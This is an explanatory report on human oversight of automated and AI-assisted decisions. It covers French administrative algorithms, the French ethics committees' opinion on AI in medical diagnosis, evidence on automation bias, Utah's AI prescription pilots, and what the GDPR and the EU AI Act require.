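The Defender of Rights first recommends that France set mandatory criteria and procedures for human intervention in partially automated decisions. Its report takes several possible criteria from the Etalab report, which students wrote. These criteria would specify when the person intervenes, whether the person may only endorse or reject the result, whether the intervention involves discretion or just a check for accuracy, and what other information the person considers.

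Maxwell and others propose that, before a system comes into use, the public body should define separate tasks for the human and the computer, set out the reviewer's equipment, staff and time, and test whether the intervention works. For Affelnet, the instructions might require a committee member to compare every zero with the pupil's school report and record the finding before results go out. The authority could then also tell a family how far the algorithm had contributed to the decision, which the law already requires it to do on request.

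If there are no such criteria, the Defender of Rights suggests considering a different test, devised by Huttner. The test is whether the algorithm's result is "directly applicable", meaning that it is enough by itself to supply the content of a decision. The result must be clear enough that nobody has to interpret it, precise enough to apply to the case, and complete enough to leave no room for discretion. If it met these conditions, the rules for fully automated decisions would apply automatically.

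Under this approach, an output that reads "refuse Claire's claim" would trigger the full safeguards whether or not an official looked at it, but a note that her income needs checking would not. The advantage is that an inspector can examine the output without guessing what an official was thinking. A public body could also no longer avoid the safeguards by adding a person to press a button.

The method has weaknesses too. A supplier could replace "refuse" with "92 per cent likely to be ineligible", and officials might follow the score just as closely. The method could also treat a careful human decision as automated. This would do little harm if the only result were that people received more information, but where the ban on sensitive data applies, a disability benefit office might be unable to use a clear and complete calculation, even if an official checked every figure.

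The Defender of Rights recognises that the problem is wider, since disability data appear in many social services. It asks the European Data Protection Board, which promotes consistent use of the GDPR, for clear guidelines on what counts as sensitive data. It also asks for consideration of whether the ban is a suitable protection against discrimination. Setting mandatory criteria for human work and treating direct applicability as a warning sign would probably be safer than using either method alone. The report leaves room for a combination like this because it allows criteria and procedures to be used together.

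### Recommendations on explanation

People can't easily challenge a superficial review if they don't know how the office reached its decision. The other recommendations by the Defender of Rights therefore concern transparency:

- **A right to an explanation.** The government should create one for all partially and fully automated administrative decisions.
- **Simpler duties.** Public bodies often have to follow both data protection law and administrative law. The authorities should consider simplifying these duties without reducing people's rights.
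- **Publication.** Public bodies should promptly publish the rules of their main algorithms, as the law already requires. The government should introduce a penalty for those that don't, carry out a national survey of compliance, and support local monitoring groups.
- **Permitted systems.** The government should determine which systems can support partially automated decisions. Officials must be able to disclose the parameters and their weights, but Maxwell doubts that anyone can determine the exact weights in a learning system.
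- **Help for public bodies.** The government should give them practical support. Etalab's guide needs more examples, better publicity, a version suited to local authorities and more resources behind it.
- **Help with requests.** Staff need training to recognise a request for an explanation even if it cites no article of law, a difficulty that arose in the Affelnet case. The government should provide template letters, which public bodies should display on their websites.
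- **Research and participation.** The government should support research and associations that help the public understand these systems. Public bodies should involve users from the choice of a system through to its evaluation, including on any ethics committee.
- **Better explanations.** Public bodies should link the explanation to the decision software and its legal basis, and study whether they can produce personal explanations automatically. They should use tools such as Algocate, which generates justifications, and develop others that present counter-arguments, use games or let people change an input such as their age and see what happens.

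Telling the girl that her school assessment had scored zero would have explained her rejection and exposed the mistake, but it would not have justified the decision. For that, the authority would also have had to show that the rules allowed it to count a missing mark as zero. A right to an explanation can therefore support human intervention by giving the person affected something specific to ask the official about.

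### The official response and later evidence

Before the 2024 report appeared, the higher education ministry had defended Parcoursup in two answers published by the Assemblée nationale. In one, it relied on the Constitutional Council's finding that the examination of files was not fully automated. In the other, it denied that the secrecy of deliberations showed a wish for opacity, and pointed out that courses publish more than 11,000 reports a year on matters such as their criteria. An applicant can learn from these reports what a course was looking for, but not whether anybody read her file, unless the course chooses to include that information.

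The Défenseur des droits' *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026) suggests that little has changed. According to the report, algorithms play a growing role in administrative decisions but still prompt few complaints, probably because the process is opaque and people know little about the systems or their own rights. The institution repeated its recommendations at several official meetings in 2025, but the report's passage on algorithms mentions no government measure in response.

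Outsiders also have difficulty finding out for themselves. *L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes* (Pellissier and Wagener, 2025), an empirical study, found the right of access to information about algorithms ineffective. Sometimes the law itself prevents disclosure. In 2022 the commission on access to administrative documents opposed releasing the family benefit fund's current risk model, because fraudsters might exploit it, but approved releasing the variables in models no longer in use.

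A parliamentary inquiry heard further evidence on 17 March 2026 from Soizic Pénicaud, a co-founder of the volunteer-run Observatory of Public Algorithms. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 5* (2026), the Observatory had listed 120 French systems, whereas the Dutch inventory contained 1,384. It had found budget information for only 14 of the 120. Pénicaud confirmed that public bodies still face no penalty for failing to apply the transparency rules. The Observatory's list is not meant to be complete, so the comparison reflects what France publishes more than how many systems each country uses.

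Pénicaud also warned that public bodies regard generative AI tools as harmless when they only assist staff, because they expect a person to check the result. French police use a system called Parole to transcribe interviews with child victims, and an official has to reread the transcript. Pénicaud cited British research on a different kind of tool, one that summarised social care interviews and played down women's health problems. An official who reads only such a summary may correct a clumsy sentence, but would have to go back to the interview to notice an illness that the software left out.

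## What do French ethics committees require when AI helps to diagnose patients?

France's two national ethics committees, CCNE and CNPEN, want human control at every stage when AI helps to diagnose a patient, but they also think it would be wrong to do without that help. They set out both positions in *Medical Diagnosis and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a joint opinion that both adopted unanimously. A 2021 French law on the subject requires much less. A doctor must make sure the patient knows about the software, but the law does not expressly require the doctor to check its results.

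### From the human guarantee to the 2021 law

In Opinion 129, its September 2018 contribution to a review of the bioethics laws, the CCNE put forward the "human guarantee" (*garantie humaine*), the principle that people supervise the use of AI in health care. In Opinion 130, eight months later, it said people should check that the training data are good enough and suit the purpose, that the method fits the question, and that the results hold up on a separate set of data. In 2020 the CNPEN stressed the value of "human guarantee colleges", in which developers, health professionals and patients' representatives would supervise a system together once it was in use.

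These are all forms of system-level control, and they don't specify what a doctor should do with one patient's scan. Parliament came close to specifying this in the bioethics bill. In June 2020 the Assemblée nationale adopted *Amendement No 1469* (Berta, 2020), proposed by its rapporteur. One of its stated aims was for a health professional to validate the results, but the amendment didn't require this, although it did require a record of what the algorithm had done. A later version of the bill stated that no medical decision could rest on an algorithm alone. *Amendement No 1042* (Berta, 2021) deleted that rule, and its explanatory note gives no reason.

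Other deputies wanted to go further. *Amendement No 545* (Chiche, Bagarry and colleagues, 2021) would have required the patient's express consent before doctors used the algorithm and at every later stage, but it was not adopted. The phrase "human guarantee" was also dropped from the bill, though the CCNE and CNPEN point out that the idea remains in its explanatory memorandum.

Article 17 of the law of 2 August 2021 became Article L. 4001-3 of the Public Health Code, available in English as French Business Law's *Article L4001-3 of the French Public Health Code*. It applies when a health professional decides to use a medical device whose algorithm learned from "massive data". Suppose an emergency doctor uses such a device to look for fractures in an X-ray of a patient's wrist. The law then imposes these duties:

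- The doctor must ensure that someone has told the patient about the software and, where appropriate, about the resulting interpretation, for example that it marked a possible fracture.
- The professionals involved must know that the software is in use, and must have access to the patient's data and the results.
- The designers must make sure that users can easily understand how the software works.
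- The health minister must specify by order which devices the article covers and how professionals may use them.

Article L. 4001-3 does not require doctors to study the X-ray before accepting the software's result, or to obtain separate consent for using the software. The lawyer Cécile Théard-Jallu, quoted in Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Quelle responsabilité pour le médecin*, still sees in it the idea that humans keep control over the machine. The CCNE and CNPEN more cautiously distinguish a general ethical principle from the rules that put it into practice. Their reading fits the text better. The article assumes that a professional has chosen to use the device, and other French law reserves diagnosis for doctors, so a person is involved, but a doctor could still comply with the article while accepting every result without checking it.

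### What the systems could do in 2022

The committees treated establishing the facts as an ethical task in itself, because the industry had promised far more than the evidence supported. IBM promised unprecedented help with diagnosis when it created Watson Health in 2015, but sold the business in 2022. One survey of AI applications in radiology found that 60 per cent had not been validated by any official body. In France, the health authority HAS assessed only the devices that health insurance reimburses for patients, which excluded nearly all the algorithms that professionals used. The other safeguard, the European CE mark, shows that a device conforms to the rules but doesn't show that it benefits patients.

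The best results came from image analysis. Some systems detected cancers with almost 95 per cent accuracy and could pick up signs invisible to the eye. Software for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, had worked in real conditions without a human specialist. But smartphone apps for skin cancer were still experimental, and most research on sorting emergency patients relied on old data from a single hospital.

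A figure such as 95 per cent can mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 1,000 women have a mammogram and ten of them have cancer. A system that declares every woman healthy is 99 per cent accurate and finds no cancers at all. Doctors therefore also need to know the system's recall, the share of cancers it finds, and its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct:

| Setting | Cancers found | False alarms | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
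|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious about raising alarms | 7 of 10 | 20 | 70% | 26% | 97.7% |
| Quick to raise alarms | 9 of 10 | 90 | 90% | 9% | 90.9% |

The second setting finds two more cancers but raises 70 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile is a medical question, yet the CCNE and CNPEN note that developers usually choose the setting and doctors rarely do. As with GAMIN's sheets, checking the alarms does not help patients whose cancers the system misses.

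### Why refusing the help would also be unethical

The committees start from the idea that doctors combine two kinds of thinking. "Global" thinking draws on experience, intuition, discussion with colleagues and attention to the particular patient. Algorithmic thinking proceeds step by step or by probabilities, and machines can now do much of it. A doctor who relies too heavily on AI may miss what is unusual about a case. But the CCNE and CNPEN argue that doctors who do without it will "refuse to exploit an additional, perhaps decisive, source of information".

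The press release that accompanied the opinion, CCNE and CNPEN's *Diagnostic Médical et Intelligence Artificielle* (2023), states more bluntly that it would not be ethical for care teams and patients to forgo the benefits of AI, although they must always have the means to stand back from the result. The benefits may be greatest in hospitals with few specialists. Speed also matters, since doctors have only three or four hours to begin treating some strokes.

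If a patient can suffer because nobody used a good system, she can also suffer because a doctor wrongly overruled one, though the committees do not spell out this consequence.

### Seven warnings and sixteen recommendations

Two of the seven points of vigilance concern error. The industry should explain how a system trades precision against sensitivity (recall), and everyone should remember that human control is essential but "will not necessarily remove uncertainties". Two more concern the health service, which should not use AI as a substitute for medical teams where doctors are scarce, and should put care before savings. Another two concern the risks that insurers could use AI to select the customers they want and that surveillance could spread in insurance and public health. The last concerns apps and wearable devices, which may lead people to rely on unprofessional advice or insecure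 data processing.

The 16 recommendations cover these subjects:

- To protect skills, universities and researchers should keep teaching and improving diagnostic methods that don't use AI. Researchers should study how people and AI interact, some professionals should learn to explain the systems to carers, and all medical and paramedical training should cover AI and its ethics.
- Humans should keep control at every stage of care, and the medical report should mention any use of AI.
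- Developers should provide "a certain level" of explanation and state their systems' performance and limits in plain terms. A new "digital auxiliary" should help patients to understand the results.
- Developers should justify their promises, and researchers should publish negative results. Conformity checks need better research and training, and clinical trials should compare a system's benefits and risks, as they do for medicines.
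- Developers should limit bias in algorithms and data, and the industry should define criteria for evaluating a system from the design stage. Evaluations should also cover the effects on organisations, public health and costs.
- France should hold a national consultation on how to make the systems affordable.

### What the committees mean by control

The CCNE and CNPEN replaced the term "human guarantee" with "human control" (*contrôle humain*) after much hesitation, by their own account. "Human control" is the European Commission's French translation of "human oversight". It extends from deciding to order a test to interpreting the result in context, and a doctor may deliberately ignore the system. The committees object, for instance, that some hospitals let software mark a scan as showing a fracture and file it in the central archive before a radiologist has validated the mark. Other doctors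 may then open the scan and mistake the mark for a colleague's finding.

The committees do not specify whether a doctor should read the scan before seeing the AI's output, or how long the check should take. They leave the precise arrangements for routine diagnoses for later. They recognise that doctors can trust an accurate system too much, or trust themselves too much and underuse it. To address this, they recommend training in collective discussion, particularly at the meetings where doctors from several disciplines review a case. Engineers and patients would take part in some of these meetings.

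The committees define an explanation as a reason that the user can understand and that reflects how the system really operates. If software marks a lesion, for example, the doctor should be able to work out whether to act on the mark or ignore it. This standard is demanding, and the committees write in their summary that results "must be explainable", so it is odd that they ask developers for only a certain level of explanation in their recommendation. They admit that genome analysis already combines so much information that geneticists struggle to see how it reaches a prediction. Applying the standard strictly would exclude some useful systems, which is hard to reconcile with the view that forgoing their benefits is unethical.

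On responsibility, the committees referred to a directive that the European Commission proposed in September 2022. It would have made it easier for patients to claim compensation from a manufacturer if there was no proper system of human control, because a court could then presume that the manufacturer's fault had caused the harm. The Commission decided in 2025 to withdraw the proposal. None of the committees' 16 recommendations deals with liability, so they leave open whether a doctor takes a greater risk by following a system that proves wrong or by overruling one that proves right.

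According to the opinion, when patients consent to their care as a whole, they should learn that the team may use AI, why, and with what benefits and risks. In their press release, the CCNE and CNPEN ask professionals to inform patients and obtain their consent when they use such a system. This sounds more like a separate agreement, but consent to the software is not among the 16 recommendations. Neither text covers what happens if a patient accepts the scan but refuses the software. The opinion is firmer about unexpected findings. Before a team acts on something the software found by chance, it should check that the risk is real and ask for the patient's informed consent.

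### When the software is wrong

The control the committees require works only if doctors notice the AI's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists, who rated mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, presented as the output of an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

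| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group gave the right rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions alone were right for 28 of the 40 mammograms (70 per cent). At the rates in the table, a very experienced reader checking the suggestions would get about 71 per cent right, which is almost no improvement, and an inexperienced reader would get about 62 per cent right, which is worse than the suggestions alone.

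The study can't show how often automation bias harms patients, because the researchers chose the error rate themselves and a radiologist in an experiment may take less care than one with a patient waiting. But it shows that having a qualified person look at each image is weak evidence of control, particularly if she sees the machine's answer first.

### Whether doctors lose their skills

The opinion warned in 2022 that doctors might lose expertise over time. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They studied four Polish centres where 19 experienced doctors had begun to use AI that highlights possible growths in the bowel. They compared colonoscopies that the doctors did without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They measured the share in which the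 doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

That share fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648. If the cause was a loss of skill, it happened within months to doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Recommending that universities keep teaching the older methods would then not be enough, because these doctors had learned them long ago and would have needed regular practice without the software.

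However, the study was observational, and other things changed too. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, so the doctors were much busier. With AI, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, which is also below the earlier rate without it. This suggests the workload or the mix of patients may explain part of the fall. The study does not yet prove that AI makes doctors worse at working without it, but it gives hospitals a good reason to track their unaided performance.

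### If the doctor is less accurate, what is the check for?

Microsoft has produced the evidence that is hardest for the committees to answer. Its system MAI-DxO diagnoses simulated patients by asking questions and ordering tests, as a doctor would. In June 2025, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori) reported that it solved up to 85 per cent of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while the 21 doctors in the comparison solved about 20 per cent. But the doctors were generalists who had to work without textbooks, search engines or colleagues, as The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out.

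In October 2026 Microsoft published another study in *Science*, which it summarised in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. This time the doctors had reference materials, but they got only 36 per cent of the very hard cases right, against 83 per cent for the system. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the doctors 47 per cent. So neither the doctors' lack of reference materials in the first comparison nor the choice of rare diseases explains away the gap.

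If a doctor replaced the system's answer with her own whenever they differed, patients would receive on average 47 fewer correct diagnoses per 100 of the hard cases. By the committees' reasoning, that would be unethical. So a generalist can't check the system by making her own diagnosis and preferring it. The opinion suggests several other ways to check it.

One argument for having a doctor check each case is that the doctor can verify the information the system uses. In a simulation the patient's information is correct by design, but in a clinic someone may have attached the wrong scan to the file, or the patient may have left out a symptom that she mentions only when she trusts the person asking. The CCNE and CNPEN also give the example of software that mistakes a child's normal growth plate, the soft area where a bone lengthens, for a fracture. A radiologist can correct that error without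 being more accurate than the software in general. This is the most convincing argument for checking each case, but the doctor needs a specific list of things to look for.

The doctor also has to decide what to do with a correct diagnosis. An accurate system may find a small abnormality that would never have caused trouble, and removing it surgically could do more harm than good. Whether surgery is worthwhile depends partly on what the patient fears and is willing to risk, which Microsoft's percentages do not measure. The doctor therefore has reason to discuss treatment with the patient, even with no reason to dispute the diagnosis.

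The committees could also reply that someone has to explain the result and take responsibility for it. But a doctor can do both without repeating the analysis, as doctors already do when they rely on a blood test.

Their remaining answer is to oversee the system as a whole. The opinion warns that if women are under-represented in the training data, software may miss more of their heart attacks, because their symptoms differ somewhat from men's. The software may also mistake poorer patients for healthy ones because poorer patients see doctors less often. One doctor is unlikely to notice either pattern, but a human guarantee college that compared results across thousands of patients could, and its members wouldn't need to diagnose better than the software.

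These answers justify human control, but a narrower and better-defined kind than control "at all stages". The committees' own account includes an exception, retinal software that works without a specialist, which they describe as effective. They note that ophthalmology is the only field in which France allowed an algorithm to take over the diagnosis completely. For such a narrow and well-tested task, they seem to accept that people can supervise the system without reading every image.

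### Utah's loosening review

A pilot in the American state of Utah applies a similar idea to prescriptions. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) describes an app from Nolla Health that examines photographs of a patient's face, asks about medical history and scores the severity of the acne. It can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, and it refers severe or complex cases to a doctor. Doctors are involved in the first 100 prescriptions. The AI then issues prescriptions itself and doctors review them afterwards, until the total reaches 500. After that, doctors review only a sample.

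French doctors would keep the same role however well the software performed, whereas in Utah the early reviews are a test that the software can pass. Because the test is fairly small, doctors who find no serious mistake in 100 prescriptions can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3 per cent. After 500 without a serious mistake, the limit falls to about 0.6 per cent. Both figures assume that the doctors recognise every serious mistake, which the mammography experiment gives reason to doubt, and that later patients resemble the first ones. These limits may be acceptable for an acne cream but would be alarming for a drug that can kill.

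Utah is clearer than the French committees about who is responsible. Its 12-month *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company, Nolla, fully responsible for monitoring. Nolla may not use its terms of service to exclude liability for physical, medical or legal harm that the system's outputs cause.

An earlier Utah pilot, which lets AI from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for chronic conditions, shows how contentious this approach is. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, then a random sample of about 10 per cent, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April 2026 the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter making this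 recommendation, according to the state's reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). In May the campaign group Public Citizen wrote in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that under such designs human review "becomes episodic rather than continuous".

The French committees would probably share that objection, since they don't want AI to replace health professionals. The acne pilot goes further than the renewals in one respect, because it doesn't require a doctor to have ever diagnosed the patient. But continuous review is only better if it catches mistakes, and the French requirement includes no test of whether it does. A French hospital could borrow Utah's testing without letting the software work alone. It could have doctors record their own reading of several hundred scans before they see the software's output, then compare both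 with the final diagnosis. The hospital would learn which of the software's mistakes its doctors would catch and which of its correct results they would overturn.

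## What does European Union law require of the overseer?

European Union law places almost no duties on the person who oversees a system. Two laws instead place duties on the organisations that build and use it. The GDPR bans fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, with three exceptions, and gives people a right to human intervention when an exception applies. The AI Act requires organisations to equip the people who oversee high-risk systems. As of December 2026, only the GDPR's rules apply, because the EU has postponed the AI Act's oversight duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

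### The ban and its exceptions

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal effects on someone, or affect them in a similarly significant way. One example in the GDPR's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that the article prohibits such decisions in principle, although it is worded as a "right" not to be subject to them. An organisation can therefore breach Article 22 even if nobody claims the right or complains.

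An organisation may take such a decision only in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

Public bodies usually need a law. In the housing benefit example, Claire has no contract with the benefits office, and she can hardly consent freely if refusing might cost her 200 euros a month. France's 2018 rules on administrative decisions are one such law.

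If an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must give the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express her point of view and to contest the decision. Article 22 doesn't repeat this list for decisions authorised by law, but the CJEU held that the authorising law must provide the same rights. Each right adds protection. If a caseworker reopens Claire's file but may not look at new documents, she gets human intervention but can't make her point about the back pay. If he reads her letter but can't change the result, her right to contest the decision is worth very little.

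In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR to let an organisation rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. That would matter more to lenders and insurers than to benefits offices. The proposal was part of a wider package of digital reforms. The package's AI reforms became law in July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains, but they do not amend the GDPR.

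### When a score is itself the decision

The 2023 judgment is known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA gave her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its business partners made the actual decisions.

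If SCHUFA was right, it would not have to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the lender could not explain it because lenders generally don't have the information needed to do so. The CJEU closed this gap in the law by reading "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. The calculation was automated, and it affected OQ significantly because, according to the German court, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. Calculating a score is therefore an automated decision in its own right if the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

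After this judgment, a court can ask how far the score determined the outcome, and no longer needs to establish how long a bank employee spent on the file. But the judgment sets no threshold. The score clearly plays the determining role if a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, and probably doesn't if its staff look at those applicants' accounts and lend to 40 of them. Cases in between are open to argument. According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a site about constitutional law, the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders used the score. Different evidence about the lenders could therefore lead to a different result for the same score.

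SCHUFA did not necessarily have to stop scoring people, because the CJEU left the German court to decide whether German law validly authorised the practice. The German court had serious doubts that it did.

### Would a welfare fraud score count?

The Defender of Rights left open what the SCHUFA judgment means for automated stages such as the French family benefit offices' risk score. Suppose Claire's benefits office gives every claimant a monthly fraud score from 0 to 100, and her back pay raises hers from 20 to 85. What the judgment means for her score depends on what the office does next.

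If the software suspends a recipient's payments because her score has passed 80, the office has made a fully automated decision, even without applying the SCHUFA judgment. If an official must approve each suspension but approves 97 in every 100, the office draws strongly on the score. By the CJEU's reasoning, calculating the score is then probably itself an automated decision, whatever the official's job title.

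The case is harder if the score only selects people for inspection. Suppose the office inspects the 500 claimants with the highest scores each month. The score alone then determines who is inspected, so the case depends on whether an inspection affects people significantly. An inspector who compares one payslip with the payroll file hardly affects Claire, but one who demands a year of bank statements, visits her home and holds back her benefit until he has finished affects her a good deal. If he later cuts her benefit because of facts he found himself, a human made that decision, but the score still selected her for inspection.

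A court might limit SCHUFA to cases like OQ's, which involved three parties. The CJEU wanted to avoid a situation where neither of two companies was responsible, whereas a benefits office that calculates its own score has all the information and can explain it. However, the CJEU was also worried that an organisation could avoid Article 22 by describing an influential score as merely preparatory. An office can do that just as easily with a score it produces itself.

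Even if the score counts as a decision, the office may be able to keep using it. Under the GDPR's preamble, a law may authorise such decisions for monitoring fraud and tax evasion. That law would have to provide for human intervention and include measures to minimise errors and prevent discrimination. Applying SCHUFA to fraud scores would therefore force governments to set out these safeguards in law and would give claimants a right to an explanation.

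### What an explanation has to contain

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns that right. A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough. The agency told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her information that did not explain the refusal, because it suggested that her credit standing was very good.

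An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, her value on each factor and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The agency would also have had to supply a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check the answer.

The CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a form they can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. But an organisation can't refuse to explain a system because it is complicated. For a credit profile, it might be enough to tell the person how much different data would have changed the result.

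For Claire, such an explanation might read, "If your March income had been 1,500 euros instead of 3,900, we would have awarded the benefit." She would see that the office had misunderstood her back pay. The method works less well when the rule itself is at fault. If the system also took away points because of her neighbourhood, a true statement about her income would not reveal that. The organisation chooses which change to describe, so the explanation should cover every factor that counted heavily against her.

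The CJEU also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access to information if it would reveal a trade secret. The organisation must instead give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests case by case. This means an outside body sees how the system works, even if CK does not. French law is stricter with public bodies, which may not let an algorithm decide alone if they have to keep its workings secret.

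### What the provider must build

The GDPR can entitle Claire to turn to a person, but it specifies little about what that person needs for the job. The AI Act is more specific. It divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A public body that builds a system for itself is both provider and deployer.

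Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, which include those used for admission to schools and universities or for deciding who is entitled to public benefits. The provider must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. It can build a measure into the system, such as a screen that hides the recommendation until the official has entered her own estimate. It can also specify a measure for the deployer, such as an instruction to open the payslips whenever someone's monthly income doubles. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the system must enable overseers to do five things:

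| What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean in Claire's benefits office |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The official knows that the system treats one month's pay as typical, and can see that refusals doubled in March |
| Remain aware of automation bias | The official knows that people tend to accept the first answer they see |
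| Interpret the output correctly | The official knows that a fraud score of 85 is not an 85 per cent probability of fraud |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The official can award the benefit when the screen shows "refuse" |
| Intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt, for example with a stop button | The official can halt the overnight run before the refusals go out |

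The provider must enable each of these only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a simple system may need less than a dangerous one. The official may also need her employer's permission to press the stop button, and a provider cannot give her that permission.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, which compares people with a database from a distance, usually without their active involvement. If a stadium lawfully uses cameras to look for banned fans and the system identifies one, staff may not act until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed the match. The system's logs must identify these people. The rule does not cover one-to-one checks, such as a gate that compares a traveller with her own passport.

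The word "separately" matters a great deal. If each checker would wrongly confirm one false match in five, two independent checkers would both confirm only one in 25. If the second trusts the first, the rate stays at one in five. The rule also means that more correct matches are rejected. If each checker wrongly rejects one correct match in ten, an independent pair will reject 19 per cent of them, because either person can block a match. That is reasonable when a false match could get an innocent person thrown out or arrested. It is therefore striking that EU or national law may waive the rule as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum authorities, whose mistakes can be the most serious.

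### Whom the deployer must appoint

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need. The Defender of Rights also asks for authority and competence, but judges oversight by what an official does in a particular case. Article 26 requires an organisation to appoint suitable people before any case arises.

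The article sets no minimum time per file or maximum workload, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. But "support" should include enough time. A reader with 37 seconds for each application, as at Paris 1, may be unable to oversee anything, even if that reader is a trained law professor with full authority over the ranking.

Deployers have other duties that help the overseer. They must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If a system in one of the Act's listed areas makes or helps make decisions about people, the deployer must tell those people that it is being used. Before using most such systems, a public body must assess the effects on fundamental rights and describe how it will organise oversight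 and handle complaints.

A deployer that breaks Article 26 risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or, for a company, 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover if that is more. But each member state decides how far its public authorities can be fined, so a benefits office that appoints an untrained overseer might avoid the fine that a bank could face for the same breach.

### Postponed to 2027, 2028 or 2030

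Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officially Regulation 2026/1744, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July, six days before that deadline. Its preamble says that delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Commission had wanted to link the new deadline to progress on this work, but A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the final law uses fixed dates:

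- **2 December 2027** for systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as education and public benefits.
- **2 August 2028** for systems that are high-risk because they are regulated products, or safety components of them. Diagnostic software may fall into this group, since the product laws concerned include those on medical devices.
- **2 August 2030** for public authorities' systems that were already on the market or in service before the relevant date. If the design changes significantly after that date, the duties apply sooner.

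According to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Act will take full effect in 2028. For many public services, however, the relevant date is 2030. A benefits office that introduces a system in November 2027 could run it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applied, while one that waits until January 2028 would have to comply from the first day. This gives offices a reason to introduce systems early, which is a strange result for a law about careful oversight.

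The 2026 regulation also no longer requires organisations to ensure that their staff know enough about AI. They only have to take measures that support this knowledge, although Article 26 will still require training for those who oversee high-risk systems. The regulation also allows the Commission to limit particular duties for regulated products, including human oversight, if the product's own legislation protects people at least as well. Medical device law might then govern human oversight of a hospital's diagnostic software.

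### Adding a person does not remove the duties

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, a system remains high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* explains that this is because human involvement changes neither the system's purpose nor the area in which people use it. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) gives the example of software that merely supports a recruiter.

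The guidelines are not strictly binding but will influence regulators, according to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026). The consultation on them closed on 23 June, and the Commission was expected to adopt a final version after reviewing the responses, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

The GDPR works the other way round. If an official really makes the decision, Article 22 generally no longer applies. The AI Act has a different limit, because it covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs. A program that just applies rules written by people, as the French income tax calculation does, will usually fall outside it. For a significant decision about someone's benefits, the two laws therefore combine as follows:

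| | Program that applies written rules | Learning system |
|---|---|---|
| Decides alone | Article 22 of the GDPR | Article 22 and, once it applies, the AI Act |
| Helps an official who really decides | Neither set of oversight rules | The AI Act, once it applies |

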